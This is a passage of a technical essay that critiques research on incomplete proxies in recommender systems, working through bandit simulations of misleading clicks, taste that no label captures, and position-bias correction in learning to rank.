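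Jacobs and Wallach, drawing on Messick, brought this way of thinking to computer scientists. They call what somebody wants to measure a construct, and the procedure that turns it into numbers an operationalisation. They say a good operationalisation incorporates "those—and only those" properties that bear on the construct. This excludes measures that are too narrow because they omit relevant properties, or too broad because they include irrelevant ones.

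Jacobs and Wallach's most instructive case is a record that is both incomplete and biased. Some American health systems offer extra care to the patients who will benefit most, assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, and measure need by predicted cost. But a patient's costs depend on both how ill she is and how easily she can get to a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach describe, found that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had radically different past costs, and that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Cost is too narrow a measure of need because it leaves out untreated illness, and too broad because it also reflects access to care, and it would be hard to say which fault to repair first.

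Obermeyer and colleagues could not have discovered this from the costs alone. They discovered it by comparing predicted costs with patients' health, which the model did not use. With this second measurement, they could see that what had looked like missing information was an error and determine its size and direction, at least for the conditions the measurement covered.

### What has to be assumed about a proxy

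*Measurement and Fairness* says little about how to calculate a correction. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) address this in *Ground(less) Truth* for systems that advise human decision-makers such as doctors and social workers. They write *Y*\* for the outcome the decision-maker cares about and *Y* for the proxy the model predicts, and they use "bias" for any systematic difference between the two. They draw causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to show where the difference comes from.

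One source is measurement error, which is the problem with costs and clicks. The other four arise when the decision itself affects the outcome. Courts observe re-arrests only among defendants they released, so the data contain few outcomes for any group that judges rarely released. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme changes the health that the model was supposed to predict. A social worker may act on something she heard by phone that was never recorded but also affects how the case turns out. Recommenders similarly log responses only to what they show, although Guerdan and colleagues' framework excludes systems that learn continuously from interaction.

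They divide building a model into two steps. A measurement model estimates *Y*\* from the available data, and a prediction model then learns to forecast that estimate for new cases. Engineers can test the prediction model on held-out data, but they can't learn or test the measurement model that way because *Y*\* appears nowhere in the data. The measurement model has to rest on assumptions, often simply that *Y* and *Y*\* are the same. Guerdan and colleagues found that 66 of 72 experiments on people making decisions with algorithmic help took this for granted.

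Weaker assumptions can sometimes be enough. Latent class analysis, for example, uses several flawed proxies together and assumes they are independent of each other once the target is fixed. Suppose viewers are either satisfied or not, and the service has three yes-or-no signals for each of them. The signals have eight possible combinations, so the data supply seven free frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: the share of satisfied viewers and two error rates for each signal. In general, the three signals together are enough to solve for all the unknowns, apart from which group is which, while a single signal would not be.

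Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose the signals are clicking on a film, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. Nobody finishes a film without clicking on it, so the first two are linked even among people who would love it. The method also divides viewers into two groups without establishing that satisfaction is what separates them. The groups might differ instead in whether they had a free evening.

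If no such assumption is believable, a designer can still ask how wrong the proxy would have to be before a conclusion fails. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis, which works like the range of 0.30 to 0.37 for *w*. They also recommend the "Oracle Test" of Chouldechova and colleagues, in which a designer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and lists the worries that remain. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) have since proposed criteria, based on causal diagrams, for when a proxy label counts as biased.

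The worries that survive the Oracle Test now have a name in work on image generators. Developers often tune these systems with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of pictures. Let *r̂* be the model's score, *r* the rating that people would actually give, and *T* how well the picture serves what the user wanted, all on one scale. Then

*r̂* − *T* = (*r̂* − *r*) + (*r* − *T*).

The first bracket is the reward model's prediction error, which more ratings will normally reduce. The second would remain even if the reward model were perfect. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of research on tuning diffusion models for images, Yan and Cheng (2026) call the mismatch between what people want and what a system optimises the "Human–Proxy Gap", and stress that it differs from reward prediction error.

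A user expresses an intention in words, choices or ratings. Developers translate these into a form a machine can process, build a score from the result and combine it with other scores. Each step can lose some information about the intention. If no new information enters along the way, the data-processing inequality applies, so a later step can't restore what an earlier one dropped.

But Yan and Cheng's gap covers more than incompleteness. It includes cases where developers have combined several objectives badly, for instance by giving beauty too much weight against fidelity to the prompt. The system may already have all the relevant scores, and better weights would fix the problem. The gap also includes changes of mind. Someone may at first want a picture that matches her prompt closely, then look at several candidates and decide she would rather see more variety. The record of her first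 request may have been complete, but it describes what she wanted before she changed her mind.

### Whether earlier accounts of bias leave incompleteness out

Zobel and colleagues say that existing taxonomies of bias, including two they name, do not cover representational incompleteness. They also say that, as far as they knew, nobody had examined the effect of labels that are not rich enough.

Zobel and colleagues have a stronger case with Danks and London's *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017). As they summarise it, the paper traces bias to the choice of training data, the incorrect use of attributes or annotations, failures of the algorithm, inappropriate generalisation, and users who misinterpret the output. Only the second cause resembles an incomplete record, and using an attribute wrongly is different from not having it. The last cause also differs from the problem that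 concerns Zobel and colleagues, in which the system misinterprets the user.

The other taxonomy, in Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), sorts the sources of harm by the stage at which they enter. One category, measurement bias, arises when developers choose and measure features and labels. Suresh and Guttag write that the chosen set "may leave out important factors", and their examples include using arrests as a proxy for crime and prescriptions of pain medication as a proxy for pain. Zobel and colleagues cite this version. The 2021 revision, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, lists proxies that oversimplify a complex construct as the first kind of measurement bias. Its example is a student's success, which, according to Suresh and Guttag, no single measurable attribute can fully capture.

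Zobel and colleagues could reply that this literature is mainly about unfairness between groups, whereas the failures they describe affect a single viewer whom the system misunderstands. This is partly right, since Suresh and Guttag often have differences between groups in mind. However, their revised list separates oversimplified proxies from measurements that vary between groups, so on their account a proxy can be at fault even if it fails everyone equally. Jacobs and Wallach had already argued that no system can fully capture crime with arrest data.

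Zobel and colleagues are not quite consistent about what counts as incomplete. They define representational incompleteness to include any mismatch between a proxy and what people want. Yet when they discuss earlier work on fairness, they describe treating discharge from hospital as a sign of full recovery, and say such problems arise even if the data is complete. By their own definition, a discharge record that doesn't show whether the patient has recovered is an incomplete representation of recovery.

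The claim that incompleteness lies outside existing accounts of bias is true only if "bias" has the narrow meaning those accounts give it. In the statistical sense, a proxy that omits something will usually also produce a biased estimate.

The word "bias" tends to suggest the wrong remedy. Suresh and Guttag describe a medical researcher whose model misses too many heart attacks in women. She adds more records of women, and the model improves. A colleague whose hiring model underrates women adds more women's job applications, along with the ratings that people gave them. His model doesn't improve, because the ratings are a poor stand-in for ability. Both would have said that their data were biased, but the colleague needed a different measure of ability rather than more of the same data.

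Zobel and colleagues concede that people may already know that proxies are often incomplete. Their more original claim is that when a system learns from people's responses to its own recommendations, learning from an incomplete record may do no better than choosing at random. In other settings, they say, it still beats guessing.

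## Recommenders that fail while their measurements report success

The claim that learning can do no better than chance rests on models, not records of real viewers. Zobel and colleagues invent a film service and several viewers, work out mathematically how the service would learn, and run simulations to check. Because they set each viewer's tastes in advance, they can compare the satisfaction the service measures with the satisfaction the viewer gets, which no real service can do. Their service learns about one viewer at a time, starts with no data on her, and has no data on anyone else.

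### Learning by trial

Computer scientists call the service's task a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses which lever to pull among slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. If he always pulls the lever that has paid best so far (exploitation), he may never find a better machine, but if he keeps trying the others (exploration), he wastes money on bad ones. For the film service, each lever is a category of film and each click is a payout. The service pulls 20 levers at once by listing 20 films, each from a different category.

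A simple policy is to show a random list with probability *p*ₜ in round *t*, and otherwise to show the 20 categories with the best record. Zobel and colleagues set *p*ₜ = min(1, *cK*/(*d*²*t*)), which with their values (*c* = 1, *K* = 5, *d* = 0.25) is min(1, 80/*t*). Every list is random for the first 80 rounds, and the probability then falls, reaching 8% in round 1,000. They let it fall because, as Lai and Robbins showed in 1985, the number of times the most efficient methods choose an inferior lever grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. This schedule produces about 282 random lists in the first 1,000 rounds and 466 in the first 10,000.

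The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, explores in a less haphazard way. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the idea as optimism under uncertainty: assume that each lever is as good as its results so far allow, and pull the one that looks best on that assumption. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one version of the bound,

UCB(*a*) = *m*(*a*) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*N*(*a*) ),

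where *m*(*a*) is the share of showings of category *a* that drew a click, *N*(*a*) is the number of showings, and δ is the accepted risk that the true rate is higher than the bound. Let δ be 0.05. A category with 45 clicks in 60 showings has a bound of 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91. A category with 2 clicks in 5 showings has a bound of 0.40 + 0.55 = 0.95, so the rule shows it next, although its record is worse. If the viewer ignores it, its bound drops to 0.83 and the rule returns to the other one.

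Zobel and colleagues first show that such methods work when their assumptions hold. Films fall into 100 categories. The viewer likes a film with probability 0.75 if it comes from one of the first 50 categories and 0.5 otherwise, and she clicks on exactly the films she likes. The reward is the expected number of liked films on a list of 20, which is 12.5 for random lists and 15 for the best lists. The service's average reward climbs towards 15 under both policies. That limit is correct, but the reported average after 1,000 rounds, 14.95, seems too high for the stated exploration schedule, since 282 random lists would keep the average down to about 14.3. Zobel and colleagues remark that many people would not wait 1,000 rounds for good recommendations.

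Zobel and colleagues adapt the set-up of *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, the simulated user becomes more interested in an item each time he clicks on it and less interested each time he passes it over, or the reverse for some items. Every learning method the paper tested soon narrowed both the lists and his strongest interests to the same five items, while random lists did not have this effect. Zobel and colleagues instead keep the viewer's tastes fixed, so nothing that goes wrong in their models comes from the service changing what she wants.

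### A viewer who clicks until she finds something

The next viewer likes only one rare category, such as foreign-language dark romantic miniseries, and doesn't know what the service calls it. She opens the listed titles in order until she reaches one she likes. If she likes none of them, she opens all 20.

The service lists the categories in numerical order, from 0 to 99, and still scores each one by its clicks divided by its showings. That score estimated the first viewer's taste well, but this viewer's clicks give a perfect score to every category listed above the one she likes.

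Suppose the viewer likes only category 5. The service ends up showing categories 0 to 5 near the top of every list, and she opens all six. It records a reward of 6, but the true reward is 1. Zobel and colleagues rightly call the estimate utterly incorrect, but 1 is also the highest true reward possible for a viewer who likes only one category. She finds a film every evening, after opening five that she didn't want.

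Things go much worse if she likes category 90. Two propositions explain why. Proposition 3.1 concerns ν, the first round in which her category appears. A random list of ℓ categories out of *A* includes it with probability ℓ/*A*, here one fifth, so the expected wait is

E[ν] = 1 + (1 − *p*₁ℓ/*A*) + (1 − *p*₁ℓ/*A*)(1 − *p*₂ℓ/*A*) + …

The terms are the probabilities that the category has still not appeared after zero, one, two and more rounds, and their sum is the expected wait. With a constant exploration rate ε, the sum is *A*/(εℓ), which is 500 rounds if the service explores 1% of the time. During the wait, the viewer opens 20 films a round and likes none of them, while the service records the maximum reward. If the service never explores, it repeats its first list for ever, and that list has a one-in-five chance of containing her category. In the simulations, though, the first 80 lists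 are random, so the expected wait is only five rounds.

The service can find category 90 and still lose it, because Proposition 3.2 assumes that the service prefers lower-numbered categories when scores are equal. Category 90 has a perfect score once it has appeared, because she always clicks on it, but so does every lower-numbered category, because she always clicks on those on her way down. As soon as 20 of these lower-numbered categories have appeared, they fill the list and category 90 drops out, except in exploratory rounds. Two random lists will nearly always contain 20 such categories. After that, the service records a reward of 20, while the true average tends to 0 as exploration dies away. This is worse than random lists, which would have given her a film she likes one time in five.

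In the published proof of the zero limit, the exploration probability shrinks as ρᵗ, with ρ below 1. The service might then stop exploring before it had found 20 lower-numbered categories, so the limit would not be certain. If the probability is 80/*t* instead, the expected number of exploratory rounds grows without bound, which rules out stopping too early.

The third viewer has broader tastes. She likes a film with probability 0.88 if it is from category 3, 0.62 from category 26, 0.54 from category 45 and 0.92 from category 77, and never likes anything else. Zobel and colleagues calculate that the service settles on categories 0 to 19. She always opens the first four films and carries on through the other 16 only when the film from category 3 disappoints her, so the recorded reward is 4 + 0.12 × 16 = 5.92. Her true reward is 0.88. A list with all four of her categories would give her something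 she likes with probability

1 − 0.12 × 0.38 × 0.46 × 0.08 = 0.9983.

That is the probability of finding at least one film. The baseline's reward was the number of liked films, which would be 2.96 for the same list. The table below uses the probability throughout. The 0.48 for random lists is not in the paper but follows from its settings.

| Categories the viewer likes | Reward the service records | True chance of a liked film | Chance with random lists | Best possible chance |
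|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 90 | 20 | tends to 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 3, 26, 45 and 77 | 5.92 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.9983 |

In the third case, the service would do better than random lists. Zobel and colleagues say random lists would do better here too, because they would sometimes include the three categories the service leaves out, but random lists would also often leave out category 3. The service still does better if we count liked films instead of the chance of finding one, since random lists would then average 0.2 × 2.96 = 0.59, which is below the service's 0.88. So in the case they present as more realistic, the service's measurements are badly wrong but its recommendations are much better than chance.

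Even the failure with category 90 depends on how the service breaks ties. Categories 0 to 90 all end up with perfect scores, and the service has to choose 20 of these 91. If it chooses the lowest-numbered ones, category 90 disappears. If it chooses at random, as the paper's pseudocode suggests, category 90 appears in 20/91, or 22%, of lists, about as often as with no learning at all. The usual UCB formula should give the same 22%, because it adds a bigger margin to whichever of the tied categories have been shown less often. Zobel and colleagues report that the true reward fell to zero anyway in their UCB simulation, presumably because of how they adapted the rule to lists.

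Zobel and colleagues acknowledge that the failure goes away if the service shuffles each list before displaying it. Other categories then sometimes appear below category 90, where she doesn't reach them, so their scores fall below 1. Category 90 keeps its perfect score and stays on the list permanently. The measurement is still wrong, since she opens 10.5 films on average to find one, but she finds it every time.

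### A taste that no label describes

The other failure can occur without misleading clicks. The service sorts its films under 100 labels, such as drama, comedy and sports, but no label records the country. The viewer wants films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia. These make up exactly half the films under every label, and she clicks on all of them and no others. Her clicks therefore measure her satisfaction perfectly, and the only flaw is that the labels describe the films incompletely.

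The service now fills each of the 20 places on a list by drawing a label at random, with probability

*p*(*a*) = θ(*a*) / Σθ,

where θ(*a*) starts at 0.5 and rises by 1 with every click on a film under label *a*. It never falls. Once she has watched a film, the service replaces it with a new one under the same label, which has an even chance of suiting her. The published settings imply 50 films per label. A click therefore removes one suitable film and brings back half of one on average, which lowers the label's suitable share *f*(*a*) by *k* = 0.5/50 = 0.01. The expected changes in one round are

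θ(*a*): + ℓ *p*(*a*) *f*(*a*)
*f*(*a*): − *k* ℓ *p*(*a*) *f*(*a*).

Zobel and colleagues compare this to predators and prey. A label that gets a few early clicks by luck appears more often, which uses up its suitable films, but its score still includes credit from those films.

Suppose one label has 30 clicks so far and another has 10. Their scores have risen to 30.5 and 10.5, while their shares of suitable films have dropped to 0.2 and 0.4. The service draws the first label about three times as often as the second, so a film drawn from the pair suits the viewer with probability 0.25, compared with 0.30 if the service chose each label with equal probability. The same thing happens across all 100 labels, because a higher score always goes with a lower share of suitable films.

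A recommender that chooses labels at random collects, over *T* rounds, an expected

*R*\*(*T*) = ℓ*f*₀ [ 1 − (1 − *k*ℓ/*A*)ᵀ ] / (*k*ℓ/*A*)

liked films, where *f*₀ is the starting share of one half. (The last step of the published equation omits the factor ℓ*f*₀, which is 10 here.) That comes to 10 in the first round, about 3,160 after 500 rounds and 5,000 in the end, when the suitable films run out. The learning service draws on the same 5,000 but collects them more slowly. In the simulations, which average 100 runs, it stayed behind the random recommender, and results under UCB were similar.

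Running out of suitable films is a peculiar feature of this version, so Zobel and colleagues also try one in which the viewer gives each film a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and the service replaces all 20 after every round. Under random choice a label's suitable share *x* then follows

d*x*/d*t* = *f*₀ − *x*,

which is their Proposition 3.3. If the share is above one half, the films that leave are more suitable than the films that arrive, and the share falls. If it is below one half, it rises. Proposition 3.4 adds that the remaining fluctuations around one half are approximately normal. Random lists therefore go on supplying about 10 liked films a round indefinitely. The learning service was sometimes ahead of this and more often behind, and under UCB it did about as well as random choice.

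### The information in the last click

The calculations from here on use the paper's settings but are not in the paper. They suggest that the two failures have little in common.

Whenever the viewer who likes category 90 opens fewer than 20 films, she has stopped because she liked the last one she opened, so her clicks reveal her taste. A random list includes her category one time in five. In about 13% of those cases it comes last, where stopping looks the same as running out of films. Roughly one exploratory list in six therefore identifies her taste exactly, or about 14 of the first 80. A service that used this information could put category 90 at the top of every later list, and she would need only one click.

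To read them it needs a better click model, which is an account of how people move down a list and why they click. An existing model may not be enough. *DCM Bandits* (Katariya, Kveton and colleagues, 2016) studies search engines whose users, much like this viewer, click on several results before they are satisfied. The engine never observes which result satisfied them. The paper's model treats every click as a sign that the item was attractive, and it lets the chance of stopping depend only on an item's position. Applied to her, it would give all the categories an attractiveness of 1. *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) presents an algorithm that can find the best list under either of two common click models without knowing which is true, but it also assumes that people click only on what attracts them. To recover her taste, somebody has to consider that people may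 open films to inspect them.

The service could still discover that its model is wrong without having thought of that. Under the baseline model, her chance of clicking on a category doesn't depend on what else is on the list. In the first 80 rounds, categories 91 to 99 appear about 28 times in total on lists that include category 90, and about 116 times on lists that don't. She clicks on none of the 28 and all of the 116. If the model were true, this split would be practically impossible. A program could make the same comparison for each of the 100 categories, checking whether its presence affects clicks on the films below it, so no one would have to guess beforehand which category mattered.

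The timing of this check matters because, once the service has dropped category 90 from its regular lists, only the dwindling exploratory rounds provide further evidence. Every regular list then brings 20 clicks, exactly as the service's model predicts. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) describes a related problem in recommenders that learn from users who depart from their advice. When the advice becomes fairly accurate, users rarely depart from it, so the recommender has few chances to improve. In both cases, the service has to keep showing some lists that its estimates don't favour in order to detect its mistakes.

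This model is also wrong, but it is easier to catch than the misspecified model of accidental clicks discussed earlier, because it makes a prediction that the log contradicts. The earlier model fitted the log perfectly.

Asking the viewer would reveal the problem even faster. Over ten ordinary evenings the service would record 200 clicks, but if it asked her each evening whether she had found something to watch, she would always say no. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* gives conditions under which plentiful proxy data helps a system learn from a small amount of trustworthy data, and notes that a little expert data is often available in medicine, education and law. Her ten answers would show that 200 clicks did not mean she liked 200 films, though they would not show what she does like.

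### Labels that carry no information

The service cannot learn what suits the viewer who wants films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, because every label contains the same share of them. Knowing that a film is a comedy or a documentary leaves its chance of suiting her at one half. She already clicks on exactly the right films, so a better reading of her clicks would not help. Any policy that chooses by label will do about as well as choosing at random, and one that keeps returning to depleted labels will do worse. Zobel and colleagues build in this result by giving all the labels the same starting share "for simplicity".

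They justify the set-up by saying that films of the hidden kind are likely to appear under every label. That is believable, but it doesn't mean the films appear equally often under each one. Films from three countries would probably be common under some labels and rare under others.

Suppose that 80% of the films under each of 10 labels were suitable, and 10% of those under each of the other 90. The overall share would be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, so a random list of 20 films would contain an average of 20 × 0.17 = 3.4 liked films. A list drawn entirely from the best labels would contain an average of 20 × 0.8 = 16. This ignores depletion, which is reasonable if the service replaces every film it shows, since each label then drifts back towards its original share. Although the service has no label for country and no information that country matters, it gets most of the benefit of such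 a label because its existing labels are correlated with country.

This wouldn't require a cleverer rule. Under the paper's drawing rule, the scores of the good labels grow eight times as fast, relative to their size, as the scores of the others. If the random draws are replaced with their averages, the ten good labels would fill nine tenths of each list after about 70 rounds, and a list would then contain 14.6 liked films.

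In general, the most that labels can add to a list is

ℓ ( *f*ₘₐₓ − *f̄* ),

where *f*ₘₐₓ is the share of suitable films under the best label and *f̄* is the average over all labels. When the films are spread evenly the difference is zero, however many labels there are. A hundred more labels would not help if they also cut across the viewer's taste, while a single label for Spanish-language films would raise her lists from 10 liked films to nearly 20. The number of distinctions that a service records is therefore a poor guide to how well it can learn. What counts is how much the viewer's chance of liking a film varies from one label to another.

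### What it means for a failure to be undiscoverable

Zobel and colleagues call the pathology they found "undiscoverable (by automatic means) when it occurs". The plainest reading is that the service's own measure of success doesn't reveal the failure, and this is true of the viewer who likes category 90. The recorded reward is 20, the highest possible, and would be the same for a viewer who loved everything. The bandit algorithm doesn't compare this figure with anything else.

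They seem to be making the stronger claim that no automatic procedure could detect the failure. That is false for this viewer, because the comparison of lists with and without category 90 is automatic and would detect the failure within the first 80 rounds. To repair the misfit, somebody would probably still have to work out that she opens films to inspect them. Sweeney, van Adelsberg and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Model Misspecification on Bayesian Bandits*, treat such repairs as ordinary work. In their case studies of bandits that optimise user experience, common misspecifications led to lower rewards than the bandits could have earned. They extend the models to correct the problems and set out a model-building process for other practitioners.

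Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain that research on recommenders still puts optimising on historical data ahead of understanding. A team that judged its service by how many clicks it could predict would score well on a viewer who clicks on everything, even if the recommendations did not help that viewer.

The word "undiscoverable" is more accurate for the evenly spread taste. No test on this viewer's clicks and the 100 labels would show a pattern in her taste, because those data contain none. She looks like somebody who likes half of all films for no reason. Yet the service's measurements aren't misleading. It correctly records that she liked 10 films out of 20, and it also records the fall in clicks as her films run out. But the record doesn't show that all 20 could have been films she liked. Zobel and colleagues describe both cases as failures that the system cannot observe, but the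 service's estimate of how well it is doing is false only in the other case. Here the estimate is true, and the service has no way of knowing how much better it could do.

### Whether other viewers' data would help

Most commercial recommenders learn from many people at once, which changes the second case. If the service shows the same 20 films to two viewers who both want only films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, they will agree on all 20. Two viewers with unrelated tastes, who each like half the films, will agree on any one film half the time and on all 20 less than once in a million. A single shared list is therefore nearly enough for the service to identify two people who want the same thing. It can then show each of them the films the other has clicked on, which raises the number of liked films per list from 10 to 20 until the other's history runs out.

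The pattern of who clicked on what substitutes for a country label, and the service can use it without anyone knowing what it stands for. The designers specified only a record of which person clicked on which title, so this is a counterexample to Zobel and colleagues' claim that a learning system can use only the features its designers specified. Their own model can't use such a pattern because it has only one viewer.

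Real people are less consistent than these two, and a service may group them wrongly. *Online Clustering of Bandits with Misspecified User Models* (2023) addresses this problem with an algorithm that uses a graph to link users who seem to have similar tastes, and pools the linked users' data. Because the estimates of taste come from an imperfect model, the algorithm is slower to cut links than earlier methods were and allows a wider margin of uncertainty. The paper proves that, with high probability, the algorithm uses the information from all similar users and wrongly groups only people whose preferences are close anyway. This still leaves out anyone whom no other user resembles. Pooling can also make different people's recommendations converge, as Chaney and colleagues found in earlier work that Zobel and colleagues discuss.

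Other viewers' data would help the woman who likes category 90 less. It might show that people who open everything on a list tend to cancel their subscriptions, which would warn the service that her clicks were not a good sign, though in the model she keeps coming back however often she leaves with nothing. But if most viewers also open films from the top down until they find something, pooling their clicks repeats the error. Each click still depends on where the service put the film, so the categories at the top will have high scores in everybody's data, and data from a million viewers will make those scores more precise without correcting them.

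## What can be corrected in clicks and ratings

People click more on items near the top of a list, partly because they look there first and often stop before they reach the bottom. A service can correct for this effect, called position bias, if it knows how much a film's place on the list affects its clicks. Researchers on web search have worked on the problem for two decades, and their results are the best argument for calling records of behaviour "only biased".

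Some early evidence came from eye tracking. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded where students looked while they searched with Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. When the researchers secretly swapped the two, the students still favoured whichever came first. A result's position therefore affects both whether people see it and whether they trust it.

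Some recommenders still treat clicks as direct evidence of preference. *IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) describes a system for recommending products with uncertain outcomes, such as investments. The system assumes that people click first on what they like best, and that they prefer the last product they clicked to every product they didn't click. Wei and Liu allow for accidental clicks and for products that are hard to tell apart, but they treat these as random errors. If a customer stops looking halfway down the list, the system will treat everything below as rejected, and it will repeat this error for every customer who stops early.

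### Dividing by the chance of being seen

The simplest correction assumes that a person clicks on an item if she looks at it and finds it relevant, and otherwise doesn't. Let *e*ₖ be the probability that she looks at position *k*, and *r* the probability that she finds the item relevant once she has looked. If looking depends only on the position and relevance only on the item, then

P(click at position *k*) = *e*ₖ × *r*.

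Suppose people look at the top position with probability 0.8 and at a lower one with probability 0.2. Film A, at the top, has a relevance of 0.3, and Film B, in the lower position, has a relevance of 0.6. Their click rates are 0.24 and 0.12, so a service that ranks by clicks will keep the less relevant film on top.

Statisticians call *e*ₖ a propensity, and the correction, inverse-propensity weighting, counts each click as 1/*e*ₖ clicks. If the service has shown an item *n* times, and *c*ᵢ is 1 when showing *i* drew a click and 0 otherwise, the estimate of relevance is

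*r̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ / *e*ₖ₍ᵢ₎,

where *k*(*i*) is the item's position in showing *i*. On average each term equals *e*ₖ*r*/*e*ₖ, which is *r*. The estimate is therefore unbiased wherever the item appeared, as long as people sometimes look there. In 1,000 showings, film A gets 240 clicks that count 1.25 each, which makes 300, and film B gets 120 clicks that count 5 each, which makes 600. The estimates are 0.3 and 0.6, and film B moves to the top. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, built a method for training search rankers on this principle.

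The weights also magnify random variation. With 1,000 showings, the margin of error is about 0.03 for film A and 0.10 for film B. If people looked at film B's position only one time in a hundred, each click would count as 100 and the margin would be nearly 0.5. Practitioners usually cap the weights to limit this variation, but with a cap of 10, the estimate for film B in that position would average 0.06, a tenth of the true value. In *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, Oosterhuis (2022) finds it surprising that most work in the field stresses that its estimators are unbiased and then uses capped versions in its experiments.

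The propensities also describe an average person. Suppose patient searchers look at a given position with probability 0.6 and hurried ones with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.4. If only patient people search for an item with a relevance of 0.3, its click rate there will be 0.18, and dividing by 0.4 overestimates its relevance as 0.45. In *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose weights that depend on who is searching, and prove that the result is unbiased under assumptions they call mild.

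### When items never change places

All this requires the service to know the propensities, meaning the probability that people look at each position. If it doesn't know them and has always shown film A above film B, it can't tell from the log which film is better, however many viewers the log contains. The click rates of 0.24 for A and 0.12 for B could result from propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 and relevances of 0.3 and 0.6, which would make B the better film. They could also result from people looking at both positions with probability 0.8, in which case the relevances are 0.3 and 0.15 and A is better.

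The service can find out which explanation is right by showing the films in the opposite order to a few randomly chosen viewers. Film B's click rate at the top will be 0.48 if the first explanation is right and 0.12 if the second is. If it is 0.48, dividing film B's click rate in the lower position, 0.12, by its rate at the top cancels out the film's relevance and shows that people look at the lower position a quarter as often as the top one. The service still can't tell whether they look at the top position always or only 80% of the time, but this doesn't affect the ranking, because it scales every film's relevance by the same factor.

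In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) represent each position as a dot and join two dots with a line if some item has appeared in both positions. They prove that clicks determine relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if the lines connect all the dots. If the dots fall into *K* separate groups, *K* − 1 swaps are enough to connect them, so a service doesn't have to swap every item with every other.

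An example from Oosterhuis shows that clicks may not be enough to rank items that never share a position. A search engine shows some people items A, B, C and D in that order, with click rates of 0.90, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.05. It shows the others B, A, D and C, with click rates of 0.80, 0.72, 0.20 and 0.10. A and B swap positions, and so do C and D, but no item moves between the top two positions and the bottom two. If people always look at the first position, A has a relevance of 0.9 and B of 0.8. But the clicks show only that C is twice as relevant as D. C could have a relevance of 1, making it the best of the four, or 0.5, making it the third best. Showing C in one of the top two positions for some searches would determine its relevance.

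Position alone rarely causes much difficulty of this kind. Chen and colleagues found that two standard research datasets met the condition when position was the only influence on whether people looked. But attention also depends on things like the type of result, and each combination of influences needs its own dot. When they added randomly assigned types of context to the data, 20 types were enough to break the connection in one dataset and 200 in the other. In TianGong-ST, a large log of real searches, they counted 20,704 combinations of position and result type, which fell into 2,900 separate groups. A more realistic model of attention can therefore be harder to estimate from the same log.

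Showing similar items in different positions can sometimes replace swapping the same item between positions. The "two-tower" models that companies such as Airbnb and Yandex use for search predict a click from the sum of two scores, one for the position and one that a neural network computes from the item's features. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show that nearly identical items in different positions let a model compare those positions, provided relevance changes smoothly with the features. They also explain why, in earlier studies, models trained on clicks from a good search engine ranked worse than models trained on clicks from a poor one. One reason is that a good engine may rarely move items around. Even with enough movement, a model with wrong assumptions about user behaviour can do worse if its errors are related to where the engine places items.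 Hager and colleagues find that the engine's skill at ranking introduces no bias when the model's assumptions are correct.

A correction also requires a record of what people could see. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examines six months of logs from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The app logged the recommendation lists it generated, but not whether a reader scrolled to them. Readers also reached articles through notifications, search and category tabs. On days with a logged list, the list contained the article a reader clicked 11.29% of the time, compared with 9.13% for a baseline drawn from the same day's candidates. Even when the list contained the article, the log doesn't show whether the reader saw the list before clicking. The other clicks, nearly nine in ten, were on articles with no recorded place on that day's list, so the correction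 has no propensity (the probability that the reader was shown the article) to divide by.

### How people move down a list

Whether someone looks at the second result often depends on the first. The cascade model describes a person who reads from the top, clicks on the first relevant item and leaves. In this model,

P(click at position *k*) = *r*ₖ (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₖ₋₁).

If the first item has a relevance of 0.3, 70% of people reach the second. If its relevance is 0.9, only 10% do, so the second position has no fixed propensity.

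The cascade model has the advantage that a click shows how far the person read. Suppose 1,000 people see the same list and 300 of them click on the first item. The other 700 must have reached the second item, and if 420 of them click on it, its relevance is 420/700, or 0.6. The service needs no swaps, but only because it assumes that nobody skips an item or comes back for another.

Later models let people carry on after a click. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) simulates three such users. One clicks on everything relevant and rarely stops, another wants a single relevant result, and the third clicks broadly, which makes their clicks the noisiest evidence. Models with separate probabilities for clicking and stopping could also describe the viewer who opened films until she found one from category 90. Her chance of clicking is 1 for every film,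 and her chance of stopping afterwards is 1 for the films she likes and 0 for the rest.

A model can fit the clicks perfectly and still be wrong, as with accidental clicks and with films A and B. Chen and colleagues measured this error in simulations where the positions fell into two unconnected groups. Three widely used methods predicted click probabilities with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸, but their relevance estimates had correlations of only 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83 with the true values, compared with 0.52 for a model that ignored position. After they added the data from a single swap, all three correlations were at least 0.98.

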